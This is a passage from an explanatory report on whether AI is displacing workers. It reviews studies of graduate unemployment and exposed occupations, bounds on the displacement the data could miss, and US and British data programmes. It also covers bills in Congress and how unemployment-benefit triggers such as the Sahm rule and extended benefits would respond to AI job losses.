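In the newest study, Fairlie and Wu examined recent graduates, the group most likely to be affected, in June, July and August 2026. They reasoned that this might be the first summer with enough AI use at work to detect an effect. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not classified as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points,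 but the change in 2026 was still not significant.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, separates graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. Among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Losses like these could occur with little change in the figures for all graduates. If the most exposed subjects made up a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall among them would lower the overall graduate employment rate by only 1 point. Graduates who take worse jobs also don't count as unemployed.

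Ahn and Carollo find less reassuring results in the household survey. They follow people who move between unemployment and work, and use job advertisements to measure how far each industry has adopted AI. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen more among workers with high exposure to AI in industries with high adoption than among other workers. These highly exposed workers' chances of finding a job have also fallen further, but their risk of losing one has changed by about the same amount as other workers'.

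Ahn and Carollo estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump, by about 0.2 percentage points, though they describe the uncertainty as considerable. That would be about 340,000 people in a labour force of 170 million. They also see recent signs that job-finding among these workers is recovering.

### What the null results rule out

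Meng and Chen ask how much displacement could have happened without these studies detecting it. They compare the estimates with the extreme case described earlier, in which employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts. They call this full conversion, and their model is

change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time done with AI

A small change in log employment is close to the percentage change in employment. The value *q* measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. Each hour with AI saves about 0.36 hours, so full conversion means *q* is 0.36.

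They then repeated the Yale comparison with a simpler method, using data up to the first quarter of 2026. Employment grew about 1.3 percent more in exposed occupations than in others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more. Their figures imply that workers in the exposed group did about 12.8 percentage points more of their work with AI. Full conversion would have left the group

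0.36 × 12.8 ≈ 4.6 percent

behind. The interval extends to 5.0 percent, which corresponds to a *q* of 5.0/12.8, or 0.39. Full conversion is therefore just inside the range that the data allow. For Chandar's comparison, with data up to early 2025, the upper bound is 0.45 and full conversion is 0.35, so the data do not exclude it there either. The intervals do exclude a collapse, such as exposed jobs falling 10 percent behind the rest.

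The Yale result is borderline and depends on details of the calculation. In an earlier version of one check, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, Meng and Chen appeared to rule out full conversion. They had estimated the interval from 499 random resamples of the data. When they used almost two million, the upper bound was 0.38, and they could no longer rule out full conversion.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

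- AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's observed exposure.
- An hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- Without AI, employment would have grown equally in both groups.
- Displaced workers do not move into the comparison group. If they do, the measured gap exaggerates the loss.
- The people in the surveys of AI hours resemble those in the employment data.

The assumption about AI hours is the most doubtful. If hours rose in full proportion to exposure, the slope would be 1, but Meng and Chen estimate 0.23 across 22 broad occupational groups, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.56. If that estimate held for individual occupations, the share of work done with AI would be only about 3 percentage points higher for exposed workers than for others. Full conversion would then open a gap of about 1 percent, far too small for the household survey to detect. Meng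 and Chen caution that averages for broad groups can't establish the relation for individual occupations.

They also tried the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a large survey of employers. Across 686 occupations, a standard increase in exposure went with 0.7 percent less employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025, with an interval from 2.2 percent less to 0.8 percent more. Excluding full conversion with the same estimate would require a standard error 51 to 64 percent smaller, and so roughly four to eight times as much independent data.

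Without adjustment for broad occupational group, the estimate was 2.7 percent less growth, which is statistically significant. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019 gave 1.6 percent less growth, so more than half of the apparent effect could reflect a pattern that existed before generative AI.

### When the decline became visible

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for events at each firm, the decline in ADP's records became statistically significant only in 2024. SIEPR considers an AI effect more plausible from 2024, because both the technology and its use had advanced a lot by then.

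The adjusted gap became large enough to stand out from the noise in 2024, but it may have begun earlier. In the invented index that falls by 0.1 percent a week, the decline starts in the first week but takes 28 weeks to detect. Payroll data could likewise contain a small AI effect for many months before it becomes significant.

The 2024 date is also less certain now, because the adjusted decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations was no longer statistically significant when the researchers improved their data but kept the original rules for selecting firms. Under those rules, only the decline in the next most exposed fifth is still significant.

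If the 2024 date is right, researchers could have detected the decline at least eight months before Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published it in August 2025. ADP had the records, but nobody had published a comparison of young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs. The monthly dashboard now removes most of that delay for this comparison. It would not help if AI first displaced a different group, such as older workers or freelancers, in a way the dashboard does not track.

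## What could governments do with such signals?

The US and British governments have so far responded to uncertainty about AI and jobs mainly by trying to get better data. Deciding how to help workers is harder, because each kind of help requires different evidence. A government that wants to lengthen unemployment benefits needs evidence that people are losing jobs. If it wants to reserve aid for workers displaced by AI, it also needs evidence that AI caused the job losses, which fast data rarely provide.

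### Government data programmes

In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), a department official said in April 2026 that the hub would open in "the coming months" and include data that companies had never shared before.

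In August 2026 the acting labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, said OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among the companies sharing data with the department. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that the data cover how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. Usage records alone don't show whether a customer later hired fewer people, and Sonderling said large employers hold much of the missing information.

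He also promised to publish the findings. Outsiders will need enough detail to check them, because Sonderling has already predicted that AI will mostly help people in their jobs and create new ones. Trust in official figures has also weakened since President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has asked companies for pooled data on how they use AI and how it changes work. The data would go to a new government body, the AI Economics Institute. Companies can refuse, and it is unclear how many have agreed. Sage, which provides payroll services, is reportedly willing, and its records could supply the employment data that AI usage records lack.

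Other data may become less timely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is reportedly moving its state estimates of job openings from monthly to annual publication. If openings in a state with many technology firms fell in January, annual figures might not show the drop until the following year.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to collect more data on AI and work. The table compares three bills. It draws on The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* and on the text of the second bill in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*, 2025).

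| Bill | What it would collect | Compulsory for employers? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining substantially due to AI | Yes, for those the bill covers |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI's role in mass layoffs, company data on AI use, new survey questions | Yes for layoff notices, no for company data |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Details such as which tasks people do with AI, where they work and how old they are | No |

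Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the first bill in 2025. Giella reports that a House version followed in June 2026. The bill is the only one of the three that would collect data from employers on unfilled posts, so it could capture the shrinkage of the invented customer service team, which had no layoffs.

The PREPARE Act would also create a regular series on how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. The Census Bureau would have 18 months to publish the first figures and could draw on private payroll data and state projects that add occupations to wage records.

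The bill would also require forecasts for at least 15 such occupations. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, and the Department of Labor would later score its accuracy. If the ranges are well judged, employment should fall inside them about 60 percent of the time, or in about 9 of 15 occupations. Forecasters would also have to compare their results with a simple benchmark, such as a continuation of past trends, which would show whether official forecasts of AI's effects are any better than the benchmark.

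### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

Voluntary data have a selection problem. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that firms may decline to take part if the effects on their workforce are sensitive. Suppose a government asks 100 firms of equal size for their payroll data. AI has led 20 of them to cut junior staff by 10 percent, and the other 80 have changed nothing, so junior employment has fallen by 2 percent. If 10 of the firms that made cuts refuse, the data show a fall of 1.1 percent. If the other 10 withdraw a year later, the data show no fall, even though junior employment across the 100 firms is still down 2 percent.

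Companies can also cut off access to a data source that works well. Twitter's restrictions on data access since 2023 have made an accurate method of forecasting unemployment claims hard to use. A government can reduce this risk by negotiating a notice period and the right to keep past data, and by not relying on a single company.

Privacy rules limit what a government can do with the data. The PREPARE Act would keep companies' data confidential, allow it to be used only for statistics, and ban its use in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. These protections could persuade more firms to join. A published total could still trigger help for everyone in a state, but officials could not use one firm's records to decide whether its former workers qualified for aid.

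The bill also asks for anonymised data, which an agency could not link to the same firms' payrolls. A statistical agency could instead receive the data with the firms' names, link it to payrolls confidentially and publish only totals, much as the Census Bureau does with wage records.

Governments can require reports from firms that would rather not answer, but those firms may not know how much AI contributed to a layoff. Under the PREPARE Act, an employer would have to say in a mass layoff notice whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses. The Department of Labor would publish guidance on both. New York had no such guidance, and none of its employers mentioned AI. Even with guidance, two honest managers could disagree about the same layoff, with one estimating AI's share at 10 percent and the other at 60 percent.

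States are adding their own requirements. From July 2027, California must publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement, Giella reports. If California employers answer as New York's did, the summaries will show almost no displacement. New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

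Employers can report each worker's occupation and when the firm started using an AI system more reliably than they can say what would have happened without it. At the July 2026 Senate hearing, Palagashvili asked lawmakers to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file, Roll Call reports. She also proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and pay. The wage records would cover nearly all employers, including those that would never volunteer the information. They arrive too late to give early warning, but could show whether the fast data had been right.

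### What each measure has to establish

| Measure | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Collecting more data | AI could plausibly displace many workers |
| Longer unemployment benefits | More people are losing jobs or staying out of work |
| Subsidies for hiring young people | Young people are struggling to get a first job |
| A tax on AI companies to compensate workers | AI has caused losses overall |
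| Extra aid only for workers displaced by AI | AI caused those particular workers' losses |

Fast data can already supply the evidence for the first three measures, at least in a large downturn. The last two require evidence that AI caused the job losses. A tax requires this only for the economy as a whole, while reserved aid requires it for each worker or workplace.

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released in October, combines several of these measures. It would give most unemployed people better benefits, however they lost their jobs. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75 percent of earlier pay, up to a maximum of at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In a state where that average is $1,500, someone who had earned $1,200 a week would receive $900,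 twice California's current limit.

The bill also contains a benefit that does depend on the cause of job loss. Workers displaced by AI could receive "Transition Wages" while they retrain (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) reports that the limit is 26 additional weeks and that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled committee.

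Wyden has separately proposed a tax on data centres to fund help for workers. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also make the technology industry pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to supporters in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026).

### Automatic extended benefits

The United States already has a benefit that switches on automatically. Under a 1970 law, a state pays up to 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits when joblessness there is high and rising. The basic rule uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are currently claiming it. Extended benefits begin when the 13-week average of this rate is

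- at least 5 percent, and
- at least 1.2 times its average over the same 13 weeks of the previous two years.

States may add other triggers, including one based on the ordinary unemployment rate. No trigger requires anyone to establish why people lost their jobs. Once extended benefits begin, they last at least 13 weeks, so a rate that hovers around the threshold doesn't keep switching them on and off.

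The second condition works badly for gradual losses. Suppose AI raises a state's insured unemployment rate by 10 percent a year, from 4.13 to 4.55 to 5 percent. The rate now meets the first condition, but it is only 1.15 times the average of the previous two years, so the basic rule doesn't start extended benefits. If the rate keeps rising at the same pace, the ratio stays at 1.15 and extended benefits never start under the basic rule.

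Wyden's bill would revise the triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost, which it normally shares with the states. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The national rate has reached that level in only four periods since 1948: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and the pandemic.

Even very rapid AI displacement might not raise unemployment to 8.5 percent. If, as Meng and Chen assume, a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed and 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, AI would have to displace

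(8.5 − 4.5) × 0.45 / 0.25 = 7.2 percent

of all workers every month to raise unemployment from 4.5 to 8.5 percent and keep it there. If jobs became so scarce that only 20 percent left unemployment each month, the figure would be 3.2 percent, which is still enormous. The 8.5 percent trigger would help in a severe slump but would miss most of the AI losses that researchers are now trying to detect.

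### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a more sensitive trigger in 2019, to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. It uses the national unemployment rate, averaged over three months:

Sahm indicator = current average − lowest average in the previous 12 months

The rule signals a recession when the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points. Because it measures a rise rather than a level, it can respond long before unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, AI would have to displace about 0.9 percent of workers a month to trigger it. In a labour force of 170 million, that is about 1.5 million people a month.

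The Sahm rule also stops signalling if unemployment settles at its new level. A year after the rise, the lowest three-month average unemployment rate in the previous 12 months is as high as the current one, so the indicator returns to zero even if AI is still displacing 1.5 million people a month.

In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent, 0.53 percentage points above its low of 3.60, but no recession followed. Part of the increase came from people joining the labour force to look for work, not from layoffs. A rule that had closely matched past recessions gave a false alarm because unemployment rose for a different reason. AI could similarly change how unemployment relates to job losses.

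### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance is an example of aid that depended on the cause of a job loss. The federal programme offered retraining and income support to people who had lost jobs because of foreign trade. Workers, their union, their employer or state officials petitioned the Department of Labor. Investigators then examined the firm's sales and employment, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports.

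The standard of proof strongly affected who received help. Under the original 1962 law, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job losses. The government approved no workers' petitions for about seven years. A 1974 law required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, even if other causes mattered more. Many workers qualified after that. Congress let the authority to approve new groups lapse in July 2022.

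Investigators certified groups of workers, so they didn't have to decide which individuals had lost their jobs to imports. An AI programme would probably have to do the same. Suppose an employer lays off 100 people and attributes 30 percent of the losses to AI. Nobody can tell which 30 people lost their jobs to AI. All 100 might qualify under the looser test, including the 70 who would have lost their jobs anyway, but none would qualify if AI had to be the main cause.

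Job losses would also be harder to trace to AI than to imports. Customs officials record imports by product, but nobody records which tasks AI has taken over in each firm. If a company replaces a call-centre contractor with AI, the people who lose their jobs work for the contractor, which may not use AI at all. And if a company shrinks a team by not replacing people who leave, there are no laid-off workers to file a petition.

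### A trigger based on claims from exposed jobs

California's tracker could support a rule that extends everyone's unemployment benefits when claims from exposed jobs surge. The three-month average for highly exposed occupations was about 50,000 claims a month in October 2026. These occupations account for about 30 percent of claims, so a 10 percent rise among them increases the state total by only 3 percent. A trigger based on exposed jobs could respond to losses that one based on total claims would miss.

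The rule might compare the latest three-month average with the average for the same months of the previous two years. It would extend benefits by 13 weeks for all claimants once the latest average was at least 10 percent higher. Reaching that threshold would take 5,000 extra claims a month, or about 8,600 extra layoffs if 58 percent of laid-off workers filed, as they did at the six companies in the tracker's test.

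The rule must also specify how long the average has to stay above the threshold. If claims suddenly rise by 20 percent and stay there, the three-month average passes the threshold after the second month. A rule that acts on a single reading would start then, while one that requires two readings in a row would start a month later.

Waiting for the second reading reduces false alarms. Suppose that in normal times the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 percent and the errors in monthly claims are independent. Suppose also that 10,000 people a month use up their regular benefits and then draw eight extra weeks on average, at $400 a week. A false alarm that extends benefits for three months then costs

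3 × 10,000 × 8 × $400 = $96 million

| | One reading above 10% | Two readings in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a 20% jump to the start, including publication | About 2½ months | About 3½ months |
| Chance of a false reading in a given month | 2.3% | 0.65% |
| Average yearly cost of false alarms | $26 million | $7.5 million |

The cost estimates are on the high side because they include a separate extension for every false reading. Requiring a second reading cuts false alarms by about 70 percent. The reduction would be larger if the two three-month averages didn't have two months in common.

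During a real surge, waiting an extra month would cost 10,000 people about four weeks of benefits each, or $16 million in total. If a surge came once every ten years, that loss would average $1.6 million a year, far less than the roughly $19 million a year saved by waiting for the second reading. But the money spent in a false alarm goes to people who have been out of work for six months, so most of it isn't wasted. If only a tenth of it counts as waste, the two rules cost about the same.

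Workers laid off at the start of the surge lose nothing in either case, because their regular benefits last 26 weeks. Extended benefits therefore suit fast data that take a few months to become reliable. To prevent layoffs, for example by subsidising shorter working hours, governments would have to act on an earlier and less certain signal.

Adding a test for AI would make the rule less sensitive. The state could require claims from exposed jobs to rise 10 percent more than claims from other jobs. If the errors in the two groups are equally large and independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 7 percent, up from 5 for a single group, and the threshold must rise to 14 percent to keep the same rate of false alarms. Even then, a slump in technology hiring unrelated to AI could set off the trigger.

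People may also change their behaviour once money depends on the figures. If only workers in exposed occupations received extra weeks of benefits, an office worker with varied duties would have a reason to list an exposed occupation on the claim form. Extending everyone's benefits removes that incentive. If the federal government pays the whole cost, a state gains whenever its trigger is on, so it has little reason to correct coding errors that inflate claims from exposed jobs.

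Officials could also influence the trigger through the exposure score, since changing one weight in the usual formula moves millions of workers into or out of the exposed group. The law would need to specify in advance which score and version to use, and let an independent agency update them on a set schedule. The law should also keep the original baseline once benefits begin. Otherwise, in a long slump, the high claims of the first year would raise the comparison level and end the benefits while people still needed them.

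### Young people who were never hired

A trigger based on unemployment claims would probably not have responded to the fall in young people's employment at ADP's clients, which came mainly from reduced hiring. Even if another signal had triggered extended benefits, new graduates usually have no regular benefits to extend.

Wyden's bill would create a separate allowance for jobseekers who don't qualify for regular unemployment benefits. A 2023 version set it at $250 a week and included new entrants to the workforce (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). NELP, a workers' rights group, lists recent graduates among those who would benefit. At $250 a week, paying 100,000 people for 26 weeks would cost $650 million. The allowance would support graduates while they looked for work, but it would not create junior jobs.

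Help with hiring depends on what is stopping employers from taking on young people. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, describes a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, that considers four possible problems. Fast data could help to distinguish them:

- **Skills:** employers have junior posts but can't find young people who can do the work. Advertisements would stay up for longer and ask for skills that applicants lack. Apprenticeships could help.
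- **Matching:** suitable applicants and vacancies both exist but don't find each other. Vacancies and youth unemployment would both be high, and better job placement could help.
- **Demand:** employers have too few junior posts. Advertisements and hires would fall together, and training more applicants would do little.
- **Price:** young workers cost more than employers expect them to produce. Hiring should then respond to a wage subsidy, which a government could test in a few regions first.

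The American evidence fits a lack of demand for young workers better than a lack of skills among them, since hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen and several studies find fewer advertisements for junior jobs. The cost of hiring them may also matter, because starting pay in exposed jobs has shown no obvious fall. A subsidy for all junior hires would not require proof that AI was responsible, but the government would also subsidise many people whom employers would have hired anyway.

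### Acting before the cause is known

Supporters of early action favour measures that would help in any downturn. Someone who can't pay the rent after losing a job needs money whether or not AI was the cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published by Equitable Growth in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify withholding help that workers could use today.

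Delay can also do lasting harm. Young people who start work in a weak market tend to earn less for years, and Lipson cites evidence that less advantaged graduates lose the most. Legislation takes time too. Wyden's draft would give states until January 2028 to meet its new minimum standards. If Congress waited for conclusive evidence before drafting a law, help could arrive years after the decline began.

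The case for waiting is that the wrong policy can waste money or do harm. If high interest rates caused the slump in junior programming jobs, many of those jobs could return when rates fall, and a programmer who had spent a year retraining for another field might have done better to wait. If AI caused the slump, it may affect the new field next. Someone who trained as a paralegal in 2023 to escape AI would have chosen badly, because paralegals' exposure score has risen sharply.

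Longer benefits also lead some people to look for work less urgently, and a tax on AI could slow its adoption by firms that would have used it to grow. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research group GovAI, notes that some economists expect only modest effects on employment in the near term, while others warn of large ones within one to five years. A government that spends heavily now could therefore be preparing for the wrong problem.

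These objections are stronger against retraining or taxes designed specifically for AI than against better unemployment insurance, which helps in every recession. But replacing 75 percent of lost pay instead of 50 percent is expensive even in years without a recession, so supporters need to justify it even if AI displaces few workers.

Automatic triggers are a partial compromise, because Congress can agree on the rules before anyone knows how large the job losses will be, and spend money only if the losses occur. They work best for moderate, temporary slumps. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies. An extra 13 or 26 weeks of unemployment benefits helps someone who can find similar work in that time, but not someone whose occupation has largely disappeared.
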